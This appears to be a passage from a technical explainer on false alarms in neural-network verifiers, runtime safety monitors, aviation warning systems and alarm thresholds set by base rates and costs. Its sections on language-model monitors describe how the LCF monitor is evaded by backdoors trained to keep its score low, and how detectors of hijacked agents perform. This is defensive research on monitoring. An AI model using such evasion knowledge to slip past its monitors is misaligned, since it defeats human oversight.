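For the network trained against attacks, the exact solver proved robustness for 65.63% of images and the best relaxation for only 38.41%. So the best relaxation raised false alarms on at least 27% of the images. Using it instead of the fast relaxation lowered the alarm rate by only about ten percentage points, which suggests that relaxation itself caused most of the false alarms.

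Later researchers found ways past this barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduces a tighter relaxation that describes a unit's output in terms of its individual inputs instead of only their weighted sum. A fast algorithm based on it proved more properties than the best possible method limited by the original barrier. In *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022), Jordan, Hayase and colleagues instead used zonotopes, symmetrical shapes that can preserve some of the relations between units.

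Mirman and colleagues proved limits on what intervals can verify, using points on a line, two units apart, with alternating labels. With three points, there is no feed-forward ReLU network for which intervals can prove every true robustness claim up to the boundaries between the labels. For networks with one hidden layer, the problem remains even when there are gaps between the regions. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points (nine when α is 0.5), intervals cannot prove that any such network is robust within distance α of every point, although a one-hidden-layer network that is robust at all of them always exists.

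These theorems show that interval analysis must produce some false alarms, but not how many to expect in practice. Deeper networks can avoid the second limit, since earlier work showed that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function. Mirman and colleagues note that for networks with ordinary training, verifiers can verify only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail.

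### Branch and bound

Modern verifiers repeat the split from the two-copy example as needed. If the first bound doesn't prove the property, the verifier chooses an unstable unit and creates two subproblems, one in which the unit's input is at least 0 and one in which it is at most 0. The unit is linear in each, and the extra condition may also tighten the bounds on other units. The verifier discards each subproblem it can prove and splits the rest again. It stops when none are left or when it finds a counterexample. Some tools split the range of an input instead, which works well when there are few inputs.

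For a ReLU network, this method is complete in principle, because enough splits make every unit stable. But in the worst case, the number of subproblems doubles with each unstable unit. Users therefore set a time limit, and many properties that an incomplete verifier would report as "unknown" end in timeouts instead.

Branch and bound can remove many false alarms. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately basic entrant, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks like those that Katz and colleagues studied, other tools proved that 139 of the 186 properties hold. SuperSimple proved only 54, so it raised false alarms on 61% of the true properties. The three best tools used branch and bound and solved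 all 186 cases, with a limit of under two minutes each. When the networks were first verified, some cases took days and some never finished.

As with program analysers, the way a network is written can affect whether a verifier proves a property. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable units. Of the benchmark's 96 true properties, SuperSimple proved 28 and the best tools proved all 96.

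A verifier can also run out of memory before it runs out of time. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, standard implementations of these methods must fit the network's weights and the coefficients of all the lines on a single graphics processor. The paper adapts techniques for training large models so that several processors can share the work.

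### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, up from 16 main benchmarks the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Each of its 3,373 cases combined a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, solved 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 cases solved. Two researchers built it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

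These are the results of α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Cases | Proved | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
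| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network in the competition easily, but some of that network's properties allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are much smaller, but their attention layers multiply computed values together, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The transformer benchmark also excludes images that a simple method could verify and images on which an attack succeeded, so the last column doesn't estimate how often a verifier would fail on a typical image. Many of the 77 unanswered transformer cases are probably false alarms, since an attack with 1,000 restarts found no counterexample to any of them.

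### Certified accuracy and what it costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network still labels correctly under a particular attack. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, and a wide gap could mean that the verifier is raising false alarms, that the attack is missing violations, or both.

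The small digit classifier trained against attacks had 84% accuracy under attack, but the best relaxation could certify only 38%. Salman and colleagues also found that, for digit classifiers with ordinary training or training against attacks, the smallest distance ε at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest ε that their verifiers could certify.

Developers can narrow the gap by training a network to have tight bounds. In the earlier table, this kind of training reduced the best relaxation's false alarms from at least 27% of images to about 3%. Even loose bounds can be useful, because training can change the network until they are good enough. Salman and colleagues cite a 2018 result in which carefully tuned training with intervals achieved the best certified accuracy of its time.

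But training networks for easy proofs makes them less accurate on ordinary images. The digit classifier had a test error of 2.05% after ordinary training, 3.33% after training against attacks at ε = 0.1, and 4.09% after training for easy proofs at the same distance. Most of the increase therefore came from training for robustness rather than from making robustness easy to prove. At larger distances, training for easy proofs raised the test error much more, to 15.72% at ε = 0.2 and 39.22% at ε = 0.3.

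Training for certification also greatly reduces accuracy on colour photographs. In 2021 the best ordinary classifiers labelled more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Ladner and colleagues report that a 2026 network trained for certification at ε = 2/255 labels 83.54% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04%. For a similar network at ε = 8/255, the figures are 57.19% and 35.49%.

A wider version of the 2/255 network is slightly more accurate on ordinary images, at 85.37%, but its certified accuracy is lower, at 60.28%. It could still be more robust than the narrower network, because α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.33% of images for the wider network and 6.58% for the narrower one. If every timeout were a false alarm, the wider network would be robust on 74.61% of images and the narrower one on 72.62%. Across six such networks, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images after 1,000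 seconds each, or about 35 days of computing in total.

### When a proof is wrong

Verifiers are programs and can contain bugs, so their proofs can be wrong, which weakens the case for accepting all these false alarms. In the main track of the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award only 10 for a right one.

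A wrong answer can be a false proof, which breaks soundness, or an invalid counterexample, which is a kind of false alarm. The published totals do not separate the two. Agate had the most wrong answers, 955, and its developer describes a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. SobolBox samples many inputs and returns "proved" if the outputs it finds stay within the limits. Its developer describes these results as unsound because the search may miss the worst input.

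False proofs are hard to detect because the right answer is usually unknown. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof is accepted. False proofs are especially hard to detect in the transformer benchmark because its designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and the benchmark provides no way to check whether they are all valid.

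Two other benchmarks test soundness directly. One uses networks that encode logic puzzles with known solutions. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers planted where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer came on SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team had proposed. The tool NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers there.

Szász and colleagues showed that rounding errors can make a proof in exact arithmetic invalid for the network that actually runs. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't claim this for the faster graphics processors.

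Rounding can make it unclear which answer is right. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of breaking the property. One tool could prove that an output stays below 1 while another submitted an input with an output of 0.99999, and the organisers might have to count both as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overrule another tool's proof only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment.

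In the longer term, the organisers want to require tools to produce a proof that a separate program can check. A bug in the verifier would then matter much less, as long as the checker was correct.

### How far this reaches towards language models

No verifier can yet handle a whole language model, partly because of the number of possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that this number grows exponentially with the length of the text, and that a sound verifier that can only query the model may have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens.

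The sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition avoid this problem by leaving the language model out of the proof. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. In one version, the network recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence several ways without changing its meaning, then took the smallest box containing the resulting lists of numbers. The verifier checks every point in the box. This is another over-approximation, because most of those points don't correspond to any sentence. Some of the 662 counterexamples in the table may therefore be false alarms for real text, even though they correctly disprove the property the verifier was given.

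*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies how attention behaves in the first two layers of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. In these tests, CROWN gave better results than intervals on small models but worse results on GPT-2, so a method that is more precise on small networks may not be more precise on larger ones.

Researchers use simplified networks to interpret a language model's internal activity. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded how far these networks can differ from GPT-2 when a user replaces words with synonyms. They checked each layer separately because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". For each layer, they ran the model on altered sentences and drew a region around the activity they observed, instead of calculating everything that the earlier layers could produce.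 The proofs are therefore sound for those regions, but not for every altered sentence.

The bounds became much wider in later layers. False alarms could account for some of this increase but not all of it, because attacks also found larger differences there. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word. Even a perfect verifier would report violations in these cases, because the model is not robust to such changes.

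## Runtime monitors that intervene before a violation is certain

When engineers can't prove in advance that a system is safe, they can let it run with a monitor that steps in if something is about to go wrong. The divisor check described earlier can wait until just before the division, because the program can still stop at that point. A monitor that prevents car crashes has to act earlier, because a car needs room to brake, and at that point a crash is only one of several possible outcomes.

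A sound monitor must intervene whenever its assumptions allow a future that ends in a violation it could no longer prevent. The future that would have happened without the intervention is often safe, which makes the intervention a false alarm. These false alarms are hard to count because, once the monitor has braked a car, nobody can observe what the car would have done otherwise.

### The Simplex architecture

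The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a simpler, trusted one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints, and as recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car ten metres from a wall at motorway speed is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one. Before each action of the main controller, a decision module checks whether the action could lead to an unrecoverable state. If it could, the trusted controller takes over. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one.

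The proof holds only under its assumptions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that does not require engineers to verify the backup controller. A monitor with an unverified backup is not sound, though it may still prevent accidents.

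Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Designers use a model of the environment to work out, for each state, which actions leave a safe way to continue whatever happens next. The shield blocks every other action or replaces it with an allowed one. Because this is also worst-case reasoning, a shield blocks many actions that would have been harmless.

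### A braking example

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. A wet road or a downhill slope reduces this by some amount w. The distance the car needs to stop is

20² / (2(8 − w)).

The monitor has no access to the value of w, so its designers choose the largest value they want to guard against. The table shows how this choice affects a car on a dry, level road, where w is actually 0 and the car could start braking as late as 25 metres from the wall.

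| Assumed w (m/s²) | Monitor brakes at | Length of the needless zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 m | 0 m |
| 2 | 33 m | 8 m |
| 4 | 50 m | 25 m |
| 6 | 100 m | 75 m |

Doubling the assumed disturbance from 2 to 4 makes the needless zone three times as long. A driver who planned to brake at 35 metres would have stopped safely, but a monitor that assumes a disturbance of 4 takes over at 50 metres. Assuming too little is worse, because if the designers choose 2 and the true value is 4, the car hits the wall at about 11.5 metres per second.

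The monitor also needs a margin for the time between checks. If it checks every half second, the car can travel another 10 metres before the next check, so every distance in the second column grows by 10 metres.

Simplified descriptions of the set of recoverable states cause more false alarms. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a common method fits the largest ellipsoid it can inside the set, because checking whether a state is inside an ellipsoid takes little computation. The monitor then intervenes in every recoverable state that the ellipsoid leaves out. If the set were a box, the ellipsoid would cover 79% of it with two state variables but only 8% with six.

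Other designs calculate at runtime what could happen next. The driving system in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* computes all the positions its car could reach within a short time. It switches controllers if this region touches an obstacle or another car's reachable region. Two cars can therefore trigger a switch even if neither is heading for the other. More computation can tighten the regions, but the monitor has to finish before the next action. Some designs fall back on a stored safe manoeuvre if the calculation runs out of time. A timeout then has the same effect as an alarm, as it does with a neural-network verifier.

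### Setting a threshold from recorded cases

Worst-case reasoning requires a reliable model of what can happen, which may not exist for a robot that relies on learned predictions. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) instead use recorded cases to set a warning threshold. Their method limits the share of dangerous situations that the monitor misses, even if the predictor is poor.

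The designer chooses a score that tends to be lower in dangerous situations, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car, and records it for situations that did become dangerous. Suppose there are 19 of them. The monitor warns about a new situation unless its score is higher than all 19. If the new situation is also dangerous, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it ranks highest, and the monitor misses it, is therefore 1 in 20, or 5%.

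With 39 recorded cases, the designer can lower the threshold to the second-highest score, because the chance of ranking in the top two out of 40 is also 5%. In general, the threshold is roughly the 1 − ε quantile of the scores of the dangerous cases. With M such cases, Luo and colleagues prove that the chance of missing a dangerous situation is at most

ε + 1/(M + 1).

Calibrating on safe cases limits the false-positive rate in the same way, but then there is no limit on misses.

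The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the recorded cases and the new one is equally likely. Dangerous situations can become more or less common without breaking this assumption, since the threshold depends only on the dangerous cases. But the assumption fails if the kind of dangerous situation changes, for example when a car moves to a city with different traffic or an adversary tries to avoid detection.

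Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is much weaker than soundness. The 5% is an average over the sets of cases that the designer might have recorded. With only 19 cases, about one set in seven would give a threshold that misses more than 10% of dangerous situations.

Guaranteeing a very low miss rate with little data leads to many false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that any method based only on the ranking of M unsafe cases must have a false-positive rate of at least 1 − (M + 1)ε if it guarantees a miss rate of at most ε. With 19 cases and a limit of 1%, the monitor would have to flag at least 80% of safe situations. Recording safe cases as well can help. In tests with a small drone, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) combined 25 unsafe flights with a varying number of safe ones and got fewer false alarms than with either kind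 alone, with the same guarantee on misses.

### Results for a robot gripper and for driving

Luo and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that picked up and moved objects. The monitor had to warn when an attempt was going to fail, using a neural network's estimate of the chance of success. Raising ε from 5% to 10% increased the share of failures it missed from 5% to 10%, but cut false alarms from 11% of successful attempts to 4%. The better setting depends on how much worse a dropped object is than a needless stop.

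The researchers then replaced the network's estimate with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but the monitor flagged 90% to 95% of the successful attempts. The guarantee on misses therefore doesn't show that a monitor is useful.

Results were better in a driving test based on recordings from Boston and Singapore, in which the monitor had to warn when another vehicle was about to come too close. With 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration, the miss rate was within one or two percentage points of the target, and the false-positive rate was well below 1%. To make the cases exchangeable, the researchers took only one trajectory from each 20-second scene. On a real journey, one situation resembles the next, so several misses could occur close together. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters more to the owner of a large fleet than to a single driver, who rarely faces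 more than one collision.

### A language-model monitor that exceeded its target

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a monitor called LCF, which measures how a language model's internal activity changes from layer to layer as the model reads a prompt. LCF compares this pattern with those of 200 harmless prompts. If the pattern is unusual enough, the system returns a fixed safe message before the model writes anything. This message plays the same role as the trusted controller in Simplex, but there is no proof that the prompts LCF lets through are safe.

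LCF's threshold is the score that 90% of the calibration prompts stay below, so LCF should flag about 10% of harmless prompts. The researchers tested LCF on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters against backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training), jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model has to process).

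| Attack | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors (averages for each model) | 12.5–15.7% | 0.7–4.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 13–22% | 0–38% |
| Prompt injections | 13–19% | 0–57% |

The backdoor figures leave out two of the 56 combinations of model, task and attack, in which LCF missed about 77% of the attacks.

Min and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to chance, because 200 examples give only a rough estimate of where the threshold should be. Chance can explain part of the excess, since the true false-alarm rate would typically be within about two percentage points of 10%, and measuring it on another 200 prompts adds a similar error. But chance should put the measured rate below 10% about as often as above it, and it was above 10% in 53 of the 56 backdoor tests. Some tests may have shared prompts and so erred in the same direction, but the pattern suggests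 a systematic cause as well.

The calibration procedure may be one such cause. Exchangeability requires calibration prompts and new prompts to be treated the same way. LCF uses its 200 calibration prompts both to define normal activity and to set the threshold, so they look more normal than new prompts do. LCF corrects for this by scoring each calibration prompt with statistics from the other 199, but as described, the correction covers only the final stage, which combines the layers. The remaining bias would make the threshold too low.

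Exchangeability fails more clearly when the subject matter changes. Min and colleagues report that calibration on general instructions did not transfer to an email assistant or to questions about code. They had to recalibrate LCF on harmless examples from each setting before measuring the rates of 13% to 19% for prompt injections.

The calibration uses only harmless prompts, so it doesn't limit the miss rate. When the researchers trained backdoors specifically to keep LCF's score low, up to 76.5% of the prompts containing one trigger got through.

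### Ground-proximity warnings

Aviation has a much longer record with monitors of this kind. After the crash of TWA Flight 514 in 1974, the US regulator required large airliners to carry ground-proximity warning systems, which warn the crew to pull up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to AOPA, a pilots' and aircraft owners' association, the first versions sensed terrain only through a radar that pointed straight down, so they gave little warning of a steep mountainside ahead. They also produced many false warnings.

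The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-81-19 and -20* reports that unwanted warnings, at their worst, occurred on one in every ten approaches, and that crews began checking their instruments before acting. Pilots normally respond to a critical warning within one to four seconds, but flight recorders showed that they took from five seconds to 15 or more to respond to this warning.

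The Board linked these delays to two crashes. In 1978 a Boeing 727 kept descending towards the water near Pensacola, Florida, through nine seconds of warnings. The flight engineer then switched the system off because he wrongly thought he had been told to, and the aircraft crashed. In 1980 another 727 hit a ridge on Tenerife five seconds after a warning began. It could have cleared the ridge if the pilot had immediately climbed as steeply as possible, but he added power and turned instead.

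False alarms may explain only part of the delay. Most of the warnings came while air traffic controllers were guiding the aircraft by radar, which gave crews another reason to doubt the warnings. Experiments on trust in alarms can separate these causes better than accident records can.

The warnings still did far more good than harm. *The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents* (1982), a study of accident data and incident reports, concluded that they had dramatically reduced accidents and found no evidence that a false or nuisance alarm had caused one. This is compatible with the Board's concern, which was about slow responses to true alarms. Porter and Loomis (1981) found that ground-based and onboard altitude warnings were the first thing to prompt a recovery in about 18 serious incidents, and were apparently the only warning in six of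 them.

Later systems compared the aircraft's position with a terrain database, so they could detect terrain ahead. AeroSafety World (2008) reports figures from Don Bateman, a chief engineer at Honeywell, which makes such systems. Unwanted alerts fell from 3.1 per 1,000 flights in 1996 to 0.03 in 2003, though the later figure assumes that every aircraft had the latest equipment. Raising the threshold on the old radar would also have reduced false alarms, but only by giving crews less warning of real danger.

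### Auto GCAS

Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns, and a warning can't help them then. In the 1990s, the US Air Force was working on collision-avoidance systems for its aircraft. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) identified nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the existing technology in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, because pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings or switched the systems off.

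The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, flies the aircraft itself. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If a collision is about to happen, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, written for an effort to build open-source versions, lists the design's three priorities in order:

1. Do no harm.
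2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls an aircraft up to avoid hitting the ground, does nothing when it can't confirm that its sensors are correct or that a collision is imminent. The reasoning is that pilots will turn off a system that keeps interfering, and that an unexpected pull-up could distract or disorient a pilot and so create a new danger. A sound monitor would have to treat every doubt as an alarm.

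This approach suits fighters because they can climb very steeply, so a pull-up still works late, when there is little doubt about where the aircraft is heading. Stronger brakes would have the same effect in the braking example. Transport and light aircraft climb less well, so versions for them also need to evaluate left and right turns.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It states that flying into the ground had caused 75% of F-16 fatalities. The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had no such accidents in the eight years or more after installation. Putting collision avoidance last therefore seems to have caused few if any deaths, although we can't tell from these figures how a more cautious version would have performed. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation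 Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy would add it to two more types of aircraft.

Bateman proposed a similar system for airliners that would keep the existing warnings and take control only if the crew failed to respond. In a computer reconstruction of a crash near Bahrain in 2000, the system waited six seconds after the warnings and pulled up about four seconds before the aircraft would have hit the surface, losing hardly any height. The design target was fewer than one unwanted activation per million flights.

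## How base rates and error costs set the alarm threshold

Even under Bateman's target of fewer than one unwanted activation per million flights, most activations could be unwanted. If only one flight in ten million would otherwise hit the ground, about ten out of eleven activations would be unwanted at that limit. The right threshold therefore depends on how common violations are, how much harm each kind of error does, and how many alarms people have time to review.

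### From error rates to precision

Let p be the base rate, D the detection rate (the share of violations that a check flags) and F the false-positive rate. Out of N cases, the check raises N × p × D true alarms and N × (1 − p) × F false ones, so

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

This is Bayes' rule. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives a form that is easier to use:

odds of a violation after an alarm = p/(1 − p) × D/F.

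Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, so a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 99. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People who ignore the starting odds commit the base-rate fallacy.

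The formula also applies to sound checks. Their detection rate is provably 100%, but most of their alarms are false whenever F is greater than p/(1 − p).

### Axelsson's intrusion detector

Axelsson applied this reasoning to a computer site with a few dozen workstations and users. The site's computers write a million audit records a day, each for an action by a user or program. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day that leave traces in ten records each, which gives a base rate of 20 in a million.

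| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Even if a detector catches every intrusion and flags only one harmless case in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. Missing 30% of intrusions lowers precision only slightly, while a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 makes the alarms almost useless. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit what an intrusion detector can achieve. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the longer journal version, compares the false-positive rate a detector needs with published test results. Several detectors had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close.

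The result depends on what counts as one case. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so the detector in the table's first row raises one false alarm and two true ones a day. If it judged each record separately, it would raise ten false alarms and 20 true ones. The precision would be the same, but the 20 true alarms would come from only two intrusions. If the false alarms were unrelated, the security officer would have twelve separate matters to investigate, ten of them false alarms.

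*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) repeats the exercise with the traffic of a campus network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of the packets, a rate Erbacher considers typical, would raise 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 alarms an hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

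No team would investigate each packet, though, and Erbacher acknowledges that counting whole network sessions reduces the problem. A 1998 test for DARPA, the US military's research agency, simulated a day at an air force base with 660,000 sessions. Wrongly flagging 0.37% of them would mean about 100 false alarms an hour, enough work for nine analysts. The two networks aren't directly comparable, but the number of false alarms clearly depends heavily on whether the system counts packets or sessions.

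### The same problem with AI agents

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read records of an AI agent's actions for signs that planted instructions have taken it over. In the 11 earlier evaluations they examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. Successful attacks are probably much rarer in real use.

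One detector flagged 77% of hijacked sessions and 19% of safe ones. If half of all sessions were hijacked, its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) would be 80%. If 2% were hijacked, precision would fall to 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one, and if 0.1% were hijacked, it would fall to 0.4%.

Precision also depends on how many of a site's safe sessions are difficult. In the benchmark, this detector flagged 12% of ordinary safe sessions but 39% of difficult ones, so at a base rate of 2%, its precision could be anywhere from 3.9% to 11.7%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful actions, partly addresses this problem by reporting precision at an assumed real-world base rate.

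### The threshold that minimises cost

A threshold can have low precision and still be right. If a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, it is worth investigating 100 false alarms to catch one violation.

Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, and suppose that the evidence about a case gives it a probability q of being a violation. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − q)C_F, and passing it has an expected cost of qC_M. It is therefore cheaper to flag the case when

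q/(1 − q) > C_F/C_M.

By Bayes' rule, q/(1 − q) equals L × p/(1 − p). Here L is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the case were a violation than if it were safe. The rule becomes: flag the case when

L > (C_F/C_M) × (1 − p)/p.

At Axelsson's base rate, if a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, L has to exceed about 100. A case exactly at this threshold has a 1 in 501 chance of being an intrusion. The threshold would rise to about 1,000 if intrusions were ten times rarer, or fall to about 10 if instead a miss were ten times as costly.

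This version assumes that correct decisions have zero cost. If they do have costs, C_F is the extra cost of flagging a safe case rather than passing it, and C_M is the extra cost of passing a violation rather than flagging it.

### Finding the threshold on an ROC curve

A learned detector's score is usually not a likelihood ratio, so designers need another way to apply the rule. They can test the detector at many thresholds and plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A perfect detector would reach the top left corner.

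The expected cost per case is p(1 − D)C_M + (1 − p)FC_F. Points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope

(C_F/C_M) × (1 − p)/p,

which is also the threshold for L. The best setting is where the highest such line touches the curve. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give an example with five safe cases for every violation. If both errors cost the same, the slope is 5, and a looser threshold is worthwhile only where the curve is very steep. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, so a much looser threshold is best.

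In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) applied this method to a detector with five settings, modelled on one from the DARPA test. The third column below assumes that a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. The last column gives the expected number of alarms in the DARPA test, which had 43 intrusions among its 660,000 sessions.

| False positives per 100,000 safe sessions | Intrusions detected | Base rates for which this is best | Alarms in a day (false + true) |
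|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore all alarms) | 0% | Below 1 in 15 million | – |
| 2 | 60% | 1 in 15 million to 1 in 1 million | 13 + 26 |
| 5 | 66% | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 500,000 | 33 + 28 |
| 7 | 68% | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 333,000 | 46 + 29 |
| 10 | 70% | 1 in 333,000 to 1 in 200,000 | 66 + 30 |
| 15 | 72% | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 140 | 99 + 31 |
| 100,000 (flag everything) | 100% | Above 1 in 140 | 660,000 |

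The base rate in the DARPA test was about 1 in 15,000, so the loosest of the five settings is best. Three-quarters of its alarms are false, but the 12 missed intrusions account for 98% of the expected cost.

Changing the cost of a miss moves the best setting in the same way. At the DARPA base rate, if a miss costs only ten times as much as a false alarm, the setting with 5 false positives per 100,000 is best. The site should ignore the detector if a miss costs less than half as much as a false alarm, and treat every session as an intrusion if a miss costs more than about 55,000 times as much.

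Researchers often summarise an ROC curve by the area under it, which is the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random safe case. An area of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ulvila and Gaffney reject this measure because it leaves out costs and base rates. The detector of hijacked agents had an area of 0.879 but a precision of 7.6%.

### When review capacity sets the threshold

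The cost rule assumes that somebody can review every alarm. If a team can review only K alarms a day out of N cases, the threshold must also satisfy

N × (pD + (1 − p)F) ≤ K.

Suppose the team in the DARPA example can review 100 alarms a day. The loosest of the five settings produces 130, so the loosest the team can use is the next one, which produces 96. The cost rule would choose the loosest setting whenever a miss is more than about 38 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that ratio, the team's capacity sets the threshold, and raising the ratio further doesn't change it. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the cost rule chooses a setting that produces 61 alarms a day. This is within the team's capacity, so the cost ratio sets the threshold.

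Costs still matter when the organisation decides how many reviewers to hire. Moving from 96 to 130 alarms a day would catch a little under one more intrusion a day and add about 33 false alarms. This is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about 38 times as much as a false alarm, counting the reviewer's pay as part of the cost of a false alarm.

Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, suggest that operators with too many alarms should raise the cost of a false alarm in the formula until they can handle the alarms that remain. If the best setting then becomes ignoring every alarm, the detector isn't good enough for its environment, and the organisation needs more staff or a better detector.

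Designers may not need to know the base rate if there is a review limit. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes tests of AI monitors in which people can review only 2% of the records of an agent's work. This limits the false-positive rate to about 2%, so designers can set the threshold using safe records alone. But some monitors give many records the same score. If 3% of safe records get the highest possible score, any threshold low enough to flag a record will flag at least 3% of safe records. The team would then have to choose among the tied records at random or rank them another way.

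### What a longer queue does to delay

Reviews can be late even when a team has enough capacity on average. Suppose one analyst can check 12 alarms an hour, as in Erbacher's calculation, and alarms arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from an alarm to the end of its review is 1/(12 − a) hours, where a is the number of alarms per hour.

| Alarms per hour | Average time to finish a review |
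|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 20 minutes |
| 11 | 1 hour |
| 11.5 | 2 hours |
| 12 or more | No limit: the queue keeps growing |

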